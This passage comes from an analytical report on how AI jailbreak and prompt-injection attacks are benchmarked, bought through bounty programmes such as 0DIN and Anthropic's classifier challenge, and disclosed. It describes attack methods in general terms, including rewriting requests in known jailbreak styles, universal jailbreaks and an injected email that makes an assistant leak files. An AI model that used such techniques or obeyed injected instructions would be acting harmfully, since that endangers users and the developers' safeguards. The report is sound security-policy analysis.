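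Lakera has an advantage on the rest. Its own attacks come from the database behind Lakera Guard, so the product has probably trained on many similar attacks, even if Lakera has kept its promise. Fomin found that on Mosscap, another Lakera dataset, classifiers that had trained on other Mosscap attacks did 20 points better than those that had not. Lakera's advantage on the whole PINT test is probably smaller, because Lakera Guard is a different kind of product and PINT contains much other material.

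Lakera also chooses the inputs, decides which of them count as attacks, and can test new versions of its product as often as it likes. Outsiders cannot check the labels, and borderline cases matter when products have similar scores, because one percentage point on PINT is only 30 inputs. There is no evidence that Lakera has manipulated the test, but customers have to trust a company that benefits from the ranking.

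Secrecy has also made PINT hard to reproduce. The developer of Director-AI, a software project that includes an injection detector, built a stand-in for PINT that does not use the private inputs. The project's rules forbid presenting results from the stand-in as public scores.

Lakera argues that developers have overfitted to every public benchmark so much that customers can learn nothing from the results. Yet Check Point recommends public datasets for testing Lakera's guardrail. One of them, SQuAD, is meant to test for false alarms, but its encyclopedia passages look nothing like attacks. The harmless inputs in PINT do resemble attacks, which makes them a better test, but customers can't download them.

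### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that has no guardrail of its own to sell, runs a family of tests called AILuminate. For its safety test, it publishes 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for official scores. Comparing a model's results on the two sets would be a direct way to detect contamination. If MLCommons assigned similar prompts to both, a model trained on the practice set should score noticeably higher on it than on the private set.

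Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the consortium's current jailbreak test, released in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. MLCommons selects 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.
2. It sends the plain requests to a model and records how often the response is unsafe.
3. It rewrites the requests using known jailbreak techniques and sends them again.
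4. A group of language models judges all the responses. The increase in unsafe responses is the model's "resilience gap".

Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons chose the models mainly by number of downloads and gave their developers 14 days' notice before publication. A developer could refuse publication only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

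MLCommons leaves out closed models partly to keep its test prompts secret. When it tests an open-weight model, it can control who retains the prompts, but a closed model's developer would receive all of them on its own servers. PINT has the same problem because many guardrails are online services whose owners could record the test as it runs.

MLCommons publishes the categories of attack and the scoring rules, but not the attacks, the code or the models that act as judges. The stronger reason for withholding these is that developers could train on known prompts, or tune their models to score well with a known judge. Misuse is a weaker reason, because every technique comes from published research or from practitioners and community members, though an attacker could still save some effort by learning which versions worked best.

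The 264 requests come from the public practice set, however, so the test is not entirely secret. If a developer had trained its model to refuse them, the model might give fewer unsafe responses to the plain requests and so show a larger resilience gap. MLCommons plans to use the private set in future.

A consortium has conflicts of interest too. The authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight models are Google's. One of Google's models, Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe responses when it was attacked than when it was not, but so did models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no staff among the authors, so there is no sign of favouritism.

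Maple and colleagues also disclosed a mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. They had used one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for others, which may have made the test unfairly hard for that model. They calculate that removing the problem with the prompts would not change its grade.

Maple and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 859 responses, and the results show a drawback of secrecy. The judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those rates cannot apply to the benchmark, because they would lead the judges to flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, and the judges reported an unsafe rate of only 18.65% under attack.

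The most likely explanation is that the 859 responses, which came from different requests and models, were unusually hard to judge. Only someone with access to the withheld responses could check this. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and rely more on grades that compare each model with a reference model.

### Possible remedies

A custodian that does not sell a product tested on the benchmark avoids PINT's conflict of interest, but it still needs outside checks. MLCommons offers controlled access to authorised auditors and researchers, but so far it reports only that a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. A review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing, particularly if they relabelled a sample of the responses and published the error rate.

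Regularly renewing a test set limits the damage from any leak. Gray Swan does this through recurring competitions, and says in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it also keeps its benchmark items private. Renewal takes a lot of work, though. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026 and finished it in October. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it invites outsiders to submit new attacks, which could make later versions quicker to produce. Lakera says PINT has a mechanism for creating updated versions, but doesn't describe it.

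A new test also makes it harder to measure progress. The average resilience gap was 19.81 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons test and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that the drop does not show models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. An organiser can avoid this problem by running the old and new tests on a few of the same models.

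Developers can publish test sets immediately and still renew them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers built test sets for new threats from customer traffic, kept them separate from the training data, and released them with others, nine sets in all. No existing model had been trained on the tests, so they were fair to those models, and outsiders can now check the labels. Later models may be trained on the tests, so the developers will need new ones for those models. Their guardrail is also trained on data from the same traffic, which probably gives it an advantage like Lakera's on PINT.

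The custodian of a test could keep it secret while it is in use and publish it, with labels, once a new version replaces it. Outsiders could then check old scores without spoiling the current test. The custodian could also publish a hash of the file at the start, to prove later that nobody had altered the test. Lakera's announcement of PINT sets no release date, and MLCommons says it will not publish its attack strings because they might help attackers. That objection is weaker for an old set of known techniques, and it does not apply to PINT's harmless inputs, which Lakera could publish as soon as it replaced them.

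There is little direct evidence that these remedies work. The experiments with left-out datasets show that familiar tests exaggerate performance, but they do not compare different ways of running a test. A custodian could get better evidence by publishing half of a retired test and keeping the other half secret. If new models then improved much more on the published half, the difference would show how much contamination secrecy had prevented.

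## 0DIN: buying jailbreaks, selling intelligence and setting embargoes

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, buys attacks one at a time, whereas Lakera and Gray Swan collect them in bulk through games and competitions. Its 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, pays outsiders who report flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty programme. Most companies run such programmes for their own products, but 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models and applications, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It sells what it learns to businesses that want to protect their AI systems.

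Security companies were buying software flaws long before 0DIN opened in June 2024. According to Cyber Security News, the security company iDefense started the first public programme to buy flaws in any company's software in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. 0DIN now counts more than 3,500 researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

### From first report to payment

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Under 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026, the report goes through these steps:

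1. The researcher sends a short abstract and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN replies whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay.
2. If the researcher wants to go on, they send the full details. 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks, and the researcher must keep them confidential during that time.
3. If the two sides sign a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days. The researcher must now stay silent until 0DIN publishes the flaw.
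4. 0DIN tries to contact the developer and gives it an overview. The developer can then ask for the full report.
5. 0DIN publishes the flaw when the embargo ends, and credits the researcher unless they prefer to remain anonymous.

The abstract helps with an old problem in selling information. A buyer wants to see the attack before naming a price, but a researcher who has shown it has little left to sell. The researcher must still trust 0DIN, which alone decides the flaw's severity and the payment. Researchers can hide their names from the public but not from 0DIN, which asks for government-issued photo ID before it pays.

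The terms give a range of $500 to $15,000, but 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It reserves the $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It offers $100 for making a model reveal its hidden instructions, less than the minimum in the terms. Application flaws pay better than jailbreaks, with $1,000 to $5,000 offered for an injection that makes an application disclose private data, for example.

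0DIN also pays for some duplicate reports. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full bounty, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%, so 0DIN pays $850 in total if three people report the same $500 jailbreak. This probably discourages the second and third from posting the jailbreak online instead. For more serious flaws, people who report the same one within seven days split a single bounty.

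### Paying for breadth

0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work for at least two kinds of forbidden content, such as weapons and copyrighted text, a change Eddings (2026) announced in March in *0DIN Expands*. Eddings explains that a jailbreak that works for only one kind usually exploits a narrow gap in a model's training, which the developer can patch, while one that works for several points to a deeper weakness that is harder to fix.

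0DIN scores each jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 10 with this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of vendors whose models are vulnerable, *M* is the share of vulnerable models, *R* measures how well the technique adapts to different kinds of content, and *F* measures the quality of the forbidden output. A jailbreak that works on models from four vendors out of five and on half of all models, with *R* at 0.5 and *F* at 0.8, scores 6.65. If it worked on models from only one vendor in five and on one model in ten, it would score 4.55.

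Breadth makes sense as a measure of danger, but it also affects how much 0DIN can publish. 0DIN most wants to buy the jailbreaks that developers will take longest to fix, and it does not publish a jailbreak until developers have largely dealt with it.

### Two embargoes

0DIN has separate disclosure rules for applications and models. When it reaches the developer of a flawed application, it allows up to 120 days for a fix and then publishes. If three attempts to contact the developer over two weeks fail, it publishes within 30 days. The shorter deadline is reasonable because a developer that doesn't answer isn't working on a fix.

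The wait is slightly longer when counted from the full report. If validation takes two weeks and 0DIN signs the contract and reaches the developer immediately, it publishes within 134 days. If it can't reach the developer, it publishes after about 58 days.

0DIN sets no deadline for publishing a model flaw. It publishes after deciding, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". The terms do not define "materially" or "mainstream". If OpenAI fixes a jailbreak but Google does not, 0DIN can keep it secret for as long as it still works on Google's models. The rule also allows 0DIN to publish a jailbreak that still works on less popular models, which would put their users at greater risk.

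0DIN seems to have adopted this rule recently. In a March 2026 invitation to try its scanner, 0DIN described a 120-day timeline for "model owners" and said that it kept each flaw confidential for the first 119 days. This suggests that 0DIN dropped the deadline for model flaws between March and October, although the invitation was advertising and may have simplified the terms at the time.

In practice, 0DIN has kept many flaws secret for much longer than 120 days. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* now lists 924 reports, of which 92 are public and 832 are hidden. In March, the total was a little over 719. If both totals count the same kind of report, 0DIN has added about 205 since then. Even if all of those are hidden, more than 600 other hidden reports date from March or earlier.

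An earlier copy of 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 767 hidden reports. By the later copy, the hidden total had grown by 65 and the public total had not changed. The reason is not clear from these counts. The jailbreaks may still work, or 0DIN may be slow to review old reports.

### Where the 90-day norm comes from

Albert explains in *Everything Old Is New Again* that disclosure deadlines arose from a dispute about thirty years ago. Some researchers wanted to publish every flaw immediately, because companies ignored unpublicised flaws. Companies replied that this exposed users before a patch was ready. The two sides compromised on coordinated disclosure, a period of secrecy followed by publication.

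The length of that period has varied. CERT, the centre for reporting software flaws, adopted a 45-day policy in October 2000, according to *a sourced history of the terms* by the disclosure project disclose.io. The best-known deadline today is 90 days, set by Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. If the developer releases a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. It also gives developers up to 14 extra days if they commit to finishing a patch in that time, but it still publishes by day 120.

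Other organisations have copied or adapted this rule. The security firm Trail of Bits describes its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* as similar to Project Zero's. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days, the same as 0DIN's limit for applications. Securin's *Disclosure Policy* allows 45 to 120 days, depending on severity, and covers safety flaws in AI models as well as software, so 0DIN could have set a deadline for model flaws.

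By contrast, when OpenAI finds flaws in other organisations' software, it usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*.

Google's bounty programme does not set an embargo of a fixed number of days. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice and pays only researchers who give it time to fix the flaw, but it doesn't try to control what they publish or how. In the programme's first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led to a product change.

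Google's terms are much better for researchers who want to publish. A researcher who sells 0DIN a jailbreak for $500 may have to keep it secret for years. But Google did not pay for jailbreaks, which are the hardest flaws to fix, at the time it promised researchers the freedom to publish.

| Policy | What it covers | Time from telling the developer to publication |
|---|---|---|
| CERT, 2000 | Software | 45 days |
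| Project Zero | Software | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch |
| Trail of Bits | Software | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch |
| Zero Day Initiative | Software | 120 days |
| Securin | Software and AI safety flaws | 45 to 120 days |
| OpenAI, for flaws it finds elsewhere | Other organisations' software | Usually when the vendor consents |
| Google's bounty programme | Google products, including AI | "Reasonable notice" |
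| 0DIN, applications | AI applications and agents | Up to 120 days |
| 0DIN, models | Jailbreaks and other model flaws | No limit |

### Why a fixed clock suits applications better

Suppose an email assistant reads a hostile message and sends a private file to the attacker. The developer may be unable to guarantee that the model never obeys such a message, but it can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address, so the injection achieves much less. One company owns the product and can test the change and deliver it to every user, so a deadline puts pressure on someone who can act.

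When a jailbreak works on models from several developers, each developer has to fix it separately, and they won't all finish on the same day. Publishing the jailbreak when a deadline passes may therefore give attackers a method that still works on several products.

It is also hard to tell when a developer has fixed a jailbreak, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who could not reproduce a report and did not know whether the report was wrong or the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed. A flaw can also disappear and return as the developer changes the model's training.

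These difficulties justify a longer or more flexible embargo, but not necessarily an unlimited one. Researchers introduced deadlines because companies left flaws unpatched, and AI developers might do the same if nobody else knew about a jailbreak. Developers can usually add a filter or take some other measure within a few months, even if the underlying weakness remains.

0DIN could publish a general description of each jailbreak after 120 days and withhold the exact text until the attack success rate fell below a stated level on a named list of models. It already records test results for each model, so it would not need a new system. Outsiders could not check every result while the text was secret, but they would know what 0DIN had measured and could repeat the test once the text was published.

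### What 0DIN sells and what it gives away

0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* promises that every validated report will become an automated test, a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models. 0DIN sells these in three main forms:

- The threat feed is a subscription to the reports themselves. Paying customers get the attack texts, the models' responses, test results and rules for detecting similar attacks.
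- The hosted scanner sends "probes", automated tests based on known attacks, to a customer's AI system and reports which ones succeed.
- Detection tools check prompts as they arrive. One of them, SusFactor, scores each prompt for signs of an attack, and 0DIN trained it on attacks from the bounty programme.

*The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT* (Thal, 2026) says the feed contained more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts in June 2026. Anyone can install PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool for testing AI systems, but only paying 0DIN subscribers can load the live feed into it.

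0DIN sells the kind of attack data that Lakera keeps for itself. Its *Export* lets customers download the whole catalogue in a format designed for training their own guardrails, but they may not redistribute it publicly. A small guardrail company can therefore buy attack data instead of running a game or competition to collect it, which also benefits the company's own customers.

0DIN also publishes its taxonomy of jailbreak techniques and its scoring system. Since May 2026 it has released its public disclosures as a weekly dataset, which anyone may reuse with attribution. But Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that most records contain only a summary and other general information, and that only a small, vetted subset includes the attack texts. A developer therefore could not use most of the 92 public reports to train or test a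 guardrail without first writing new attacks.

The free scanner also contains little of what 0DIN has bought. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced the scanner in March 2026 with 179 community probes covering 35 families of flaws. Only six more probes came from the bounty programme, while the paid edition had nearly 500 based on unpublished flaws. 0DIN announced another 19 unpublished flaws the same week, alongside free consultations. The free scanner is still useful to a company that has never tested its AI system.

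Mozilla argues in the same announcement that withholding its tools would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". The argument applies equally to attack data, most of which 0DIN withholds.

### Customers see flaws before the public

Paying customers get access first. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" on the page that lists its public disclosures. The March invitation offered small businesses the 150 oldest unpublished flaws and larger businesses the 300 oldest. According to Mozilla's announcement, the paid probes let organisations learn of techniques before the public does.

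It is less clear whether customers also see flaws before the affected developers do. When 0DIN launched the feed, *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025) said that a new jailbreak would appear there within hours of validation. Under the current terms, 0DIN contacts the affected developer only after signing a contract with the researcher. If 0DIN still adds jailbreaks to the feed that quickly, some customers could read about one before the affected developer does. However, the two documents are 15 months apart, and 0DIN may have changed its practice.

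Other companies that sell information about software flaws also tell their customers early. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives developers 120 days but says that customers may receive details while a patch is in development. Another firm's *2021 Disclosure Policy* had it inform subscribers six months before the developer, then wait up to six more months before it could publish. 0DIN's terms are much better for developers than the second firm's, since 0DIN tries to notify them without that delay and gives them the full report if they ask.

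### Funding discovery or selling a head start

0DIN's defenders can argue that somebody has to pay the researchers. If 0DIN had paid $500 to $1,000 for each of its 924 reports, the bounties would have cost about $460,000 to $920,000. The estimate is rough because some reports come from 0DIN's own staff and others earned more or less, and it excludes the cost of checking them. Customers cover at least part of this cost, and they might not subscribe if they could read everything for free a few weeks later.

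People who don't subscribe to 0DIN also benefit, because every user of a model is safer when 0DIN reports a jailbreak and the developer fixes it. The developer pays nothing for the report, so 0DIN's customers in effect pay for part of the developer's security. This helps collective defence more than a company finding an attack and using it only to improve its own guardrail.

The embargo may also prevent misuse, since many of the hidden jailbreaks probably still work. But 0DIN advertises in its March invitation that attackers are often already trying the techniques in its unpublished probes. If so, secrecy does less to stop attackers, and it leaves defenders who cannot pay less well informed than some attackers.

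Selling working attack texts creates its own risk, because each additional subscriber makes a leak or misuse more likely. 0DIN requires multi-factor login and limits how fast customers can download data, but its description of the feed does not mention screening buyers. An attacker posing as a small business might be able to subscribe. That would be the worst outcome, because the attacker would have texts that most defenders lack.

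The main problem is that 0DIN decides when a model flaw becomes public and earns money while the flaw is secret. There is no evidence that 0DIN has delayed publication to protect its sales. The jailbreaks it prefers are difficult to fix, which alone could explain the long delays. But outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because they don't know how many of the 832 hidden reports describe attacks that still work. 0DIN could retest the hidden jailbreaks and publish how many still work, without revealing any of the attacks.

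0DIN could also publish old reports sooner without losing much income. In March it gave the cheaper tier only the 150 oldest unpublished flaws and withheld the newest from both tiers, which suggests that it considers new flaws more valuable or more sensitive. If it published each jailbreak after a year, unless retesting showed that the jailbreak was still dangerous, customers who pay for early warning would still get that warning. Small developers without a subscription would get the attack text late, but it would be more useful to them than the one-paragraph summary that 0DIN usually publishes now.

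## Confidential jailbreak bounties at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders for jailbreaks, but only for those that work on their own models. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak and OpenAI up to $50,000, while 0DIN, an outside buyer, usually offers $500 to $1,000. The large rewards are for "universal" jailbreaks, techniques that make a model answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In return, the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, and neither company's published terms give an end date for it.

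### Anthropic's classifier challenge

Anthropic did once hold a jailbreak contest that anyone could enter, to test a new guardrail described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The guardrail uses classifiers to check both the user's messages and the model's replies. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists what is allowed and what is not. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic then used its model Claude to generate many training prompts and replies for each category, translated some, and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks.

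Anthropic first tested a prototype in private. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. 4.4% of them succeeded, compared with 86% on the same model without classifiers.

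The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Claude graded each answer by checking whether it shared enough detail with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. This made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a real attacker can't quickly check whether a model's instructions would work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them after someone found a weakness.

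Anthropic counted 339 participants, the same number as passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't pass it. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model over about 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added awards for the other two winners, which brought the total to $55,000. That is about 18 cents per exchange, close to the 15 cents per attempt in Gray Swan's Arena, and about $15 per hour of work, though only the four winners were paid.

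Anthropic used the submissions for its own research and said it would apply the findings to later versions of the classifiers. It published the totals, the number of people who passed each level, and one line on each of four successful types of strategy, such as role-play. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, the bounty platform that worked on the challenge, gives the same four. Neither company announced a release of the conversations.

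### Pliny's demand for the data

One participant, a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator who is known for publishing jailbreaks of new models, objected to this while the challenge was still running. In *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Pliny recalls getting through about four levels before a fault in the web page let an old answer pass the rest. VentureBeat reported the fault at the time. According to Pliny, Anthropic fixed it, announced that nobody had won yet and left Pliny to start again from the first level.

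Pliny then asked in public whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free", and refused to continue unless it did. By Pliny's account, Anthropic offered a bounty but didn't release the data, and Pliny stayed out of the contest. In its own post, Anthropic confirmed that it added the prizes two days after the launch, but didn't mention the demand or give a reason for withholding the data. Anthropic had offered a reward in its earlier private test, so it may have added the prizes simply to attract more people.

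Pliny argues that no company has enough researchers to find every weakness alone, and that contributors deserve to see the results of their collective work. But Pliny also told Latent Space that publication "can be on delay" and that it is fine to keep a dataset from a direct enemy.

Entrants can sometimes get organisers to agree to open the data if they ask before they start. Pliny agreed to a themed track in the HackAPrompt contest on the sole condition that the dataset would be open, and says the organisers kept to it. But a well-known hacker has more bargaining power than most entrants. Pliny's colleague John V says several AI security start-ups build their guardrails with material copied from the group's public chat server, which has about 40,000 members. If he is right, some vendors use other people's data while keeping their own private.

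The Anthropic data would also help settle an argument about the grading. Pliny says the automated grader made many mistakes in both directions. Anthropic reports that the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and that 0.26% of all results would have been different on a second run. But a grader can make the same mistake twice, so this figure does not measure how often it was wrong. An independent reviewer could estimate the error rate from a sample of a few hundred answers, which Anthropic could provide without publishing anything.

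### The newest terms at both companies

Anthropic's current programme for biological threats is much more restrictive than the 2025 challenge. As of May 2026, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic then gives them its secret test questions and free access to a guarded model. The company pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

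Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. But Anthropic may share or publish anything they submit, so it could release old jailbreaks or pass them to another developer without asking the people who found them.

Anthropic gives other companies much less time before it discloses flaws in their software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published in November, cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A software maker can usually patch a flaw completely, which partly justifies the difference but does not explain why a jailbreak should stay secret after Anthropic has fixed it. A better reason for secrecy might be that the jailbreak still works on other companies' models, but then those companies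 need to know about it.

In mid-2026 Anthropic opened another programme, for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks, and proposed a scale for rating them. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of task it works for
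- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

A jailbreak gets the full score on the last criterion if it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating without any change to the technique. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the scale doesn't measure how secrecy harms other developers with the same weakness.

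OpenAI has run private bounties since at least July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical threats. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer two months later, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the questions to five in April 2026. All three put every prompt, model response, finding and message under a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

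| Programme | Opened or updated | Top reward | Who may take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge | February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone | Participants asked to follow Anthropic's disclosure policy |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants | Everything secret |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | September 2025 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants | Everything secret |
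| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants | Everything secret |
| Anthropic, biological threats | Terms as of May 2026 | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks secret even once fixed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement |

In March, OpenAI (2026) also announced a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak a user's information, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that only produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception when a flaw leads directly to harm and the company can take a definite step to fix it.

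These rules leave a gap between the two programmes for general jailbreaks that are unrelated to biology and that OpenAI cannot easily fix. Someone who finds one may get more for it from an outside buyer than from OpenAI.

The public bounty also requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. That saves staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If an injection works 10% of the time and an attacker emails it to 20 people, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

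### What 264 vendors accept

Other AI companies besides OpenAI also treat the two kinds of attack differently. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies in the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They sorted the passages about AI by topic, and two of them independently classified a sample of 100 to check that they agreed.

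They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

Of the 11 policies that took a position on jailbreaks, 3 accepted reports of them. For prompt injection, 10 of 14 accepted reports, and all 9 policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. The numbers are small, but the companies' explanations are consistent with these differences. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. A prompt injection usually harms someone other than the attacker, as an ordinary security flaw does.

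Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three groups:

- Proactive companies (46) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them actively encourage reports, 29 add AI to their existing rules, and 8 direct people to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent companies (115) have a reporting channel but no rules about AI.
- Restrictive companies (103) either have no channel or refuse reports about AI.

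The third label is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only 7 refuse AI reports. Many AI companies are young and may not have written a policy yet. Companies whose policies don't mention AI don't always refuse AI reports either. The coding tool Cursor had such a policy and still fixed a prompt injection flaw.

### Reporting a flaw to several developers

A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to follow five sets of rules, and some of the companies may not want the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. This is a lot of unpaid work and may achieve little. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers reported one flaw to the makers of several commercial language systems. The researchers got little response,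 and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time.

Some researchers have therefore called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for the people who file them, and relays that pass each report along the supply chain. With a relay, a researcher could file one report that lists the affected models and how often the attack works. A coordinator would check the report and send it to every affected developer and to companies that build products on those models. The coordinator could also set one publication date for everyone.

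A relay could help because attacks often transfer between companies' models, as they did in Gray Swan's Arena, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A relay would not depend on one company's willingness to help another.

Anthropic asks researchers to warn other companies about a shared security flaw, but its bounty terms, read literally, forbid a participant to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models unless Anthropic consents. OpenAI requires secrecy about all findings, which seems to prevent its participants from telling Anthropic about a shared jailbreak.

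Either company may give permission when asked, or warn the other through a private exchange between labs. Smaller developers outside that exchange would still not be warned. The companies could solve this by adding an exception to their agreements that lets participants report a jailbreak confidentially to any other developer whose model it affects. Neither company would have to make anything public.

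The developers might object that they cannot vouch for every recipient. A small company could leak the report, or a malicious one could use it. A relay could address this by vetting recipients, then sending the full text to those it approves and only a description to the others.

But a relay can't force a developer to act. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues from CERT, the long-established centre for reporting software flaws, had described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes. If this one person's account is accurate, Anthropic did not reply even with an experienced coordinator involved, though a publication deadline might have prompted it to.

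Confidentiality agreements also bind only the people who sign them. In June 2026 Pliny posted screenshots of a supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. Whether or not it did, Anthropic learned of the claim when the public did. Strict terms may make public disclosure without warning more common, because a researcher who insists on eventually publishing has no reason to join the bounty.

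### Why weapons are a special case

Developers have a better reason for secrecy about these bounties than Lakera has about its password game. A successful entry includes a detailed answer about making or using a biological or chemical weapon, which almost nobody would argue for publishing.

Removing the model's answers would not by itself make the data safe, because one of the winning entries in Anthropic's challenge included parts of an answer in its prompts. Someone would have to read the participants' messages too. At one minute for each of the 300,000 exchanges, that would take 5,000 hours, more than the participants spent on the whole challenge. A model could do much of the reading, but a single mistake might release something dangerous.

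The questions may be sensitive too, because they probably show which steps in making a weapon the developer considers most important to block. Publishing them would also spoil the test, because developers could train on them.

A universal jailbreak remains dangerous even with all of this removed, because it works on any question, and an attacker who already knows what to ask needs only the technique. Removing the harmful content makes a narrow jailbreak fairly safe to publish, since it depends on the details of one question, but does much less for the universal jailbreaks that these bounties pay for.

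### Publishing strategies without the harmful content

Anthropic's list of four strategies avoids these dangers but is of little use to other defenders, because any competent security firm would already know all four. A more useful report would explain how each technique works, which part of the defence it got past and how often it succeeded, with a harmless question as the example. Gray Swan came closer to this when it published 27 strategies with a shortened example of each.

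Anthropic's own method suggests that such a report could be very useful. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic prompts and rewrote some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another developer that understood a new style could generate its own examples in the same way, without seeing hundreds of thousands of conversations. This weakens both Pliny's case for releasing everything and Anthropic's case for releasing so little, since a few pages of explanation might provide much of the benefit.

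The explanation would also help capable attackers. Anthropic could limit this by sending the full account to other developers first and publishing it after they have had time to respond.

A developer could also hold an open contest about a harmless subject. Anthropic says its method for training classifiers works for any topic, so it could train one to block mustard recipes and invite people to try to get a recipe past it. It could then publish the failed attempts immediately, because they would contain no dangerous answers to remove. It would still have to hold back any successful technique that also worked on questions about weapons. The results would be less realistic because the contest would test only the classifiers, since Claude is trained to refuse questions about weapons but not about mustard.

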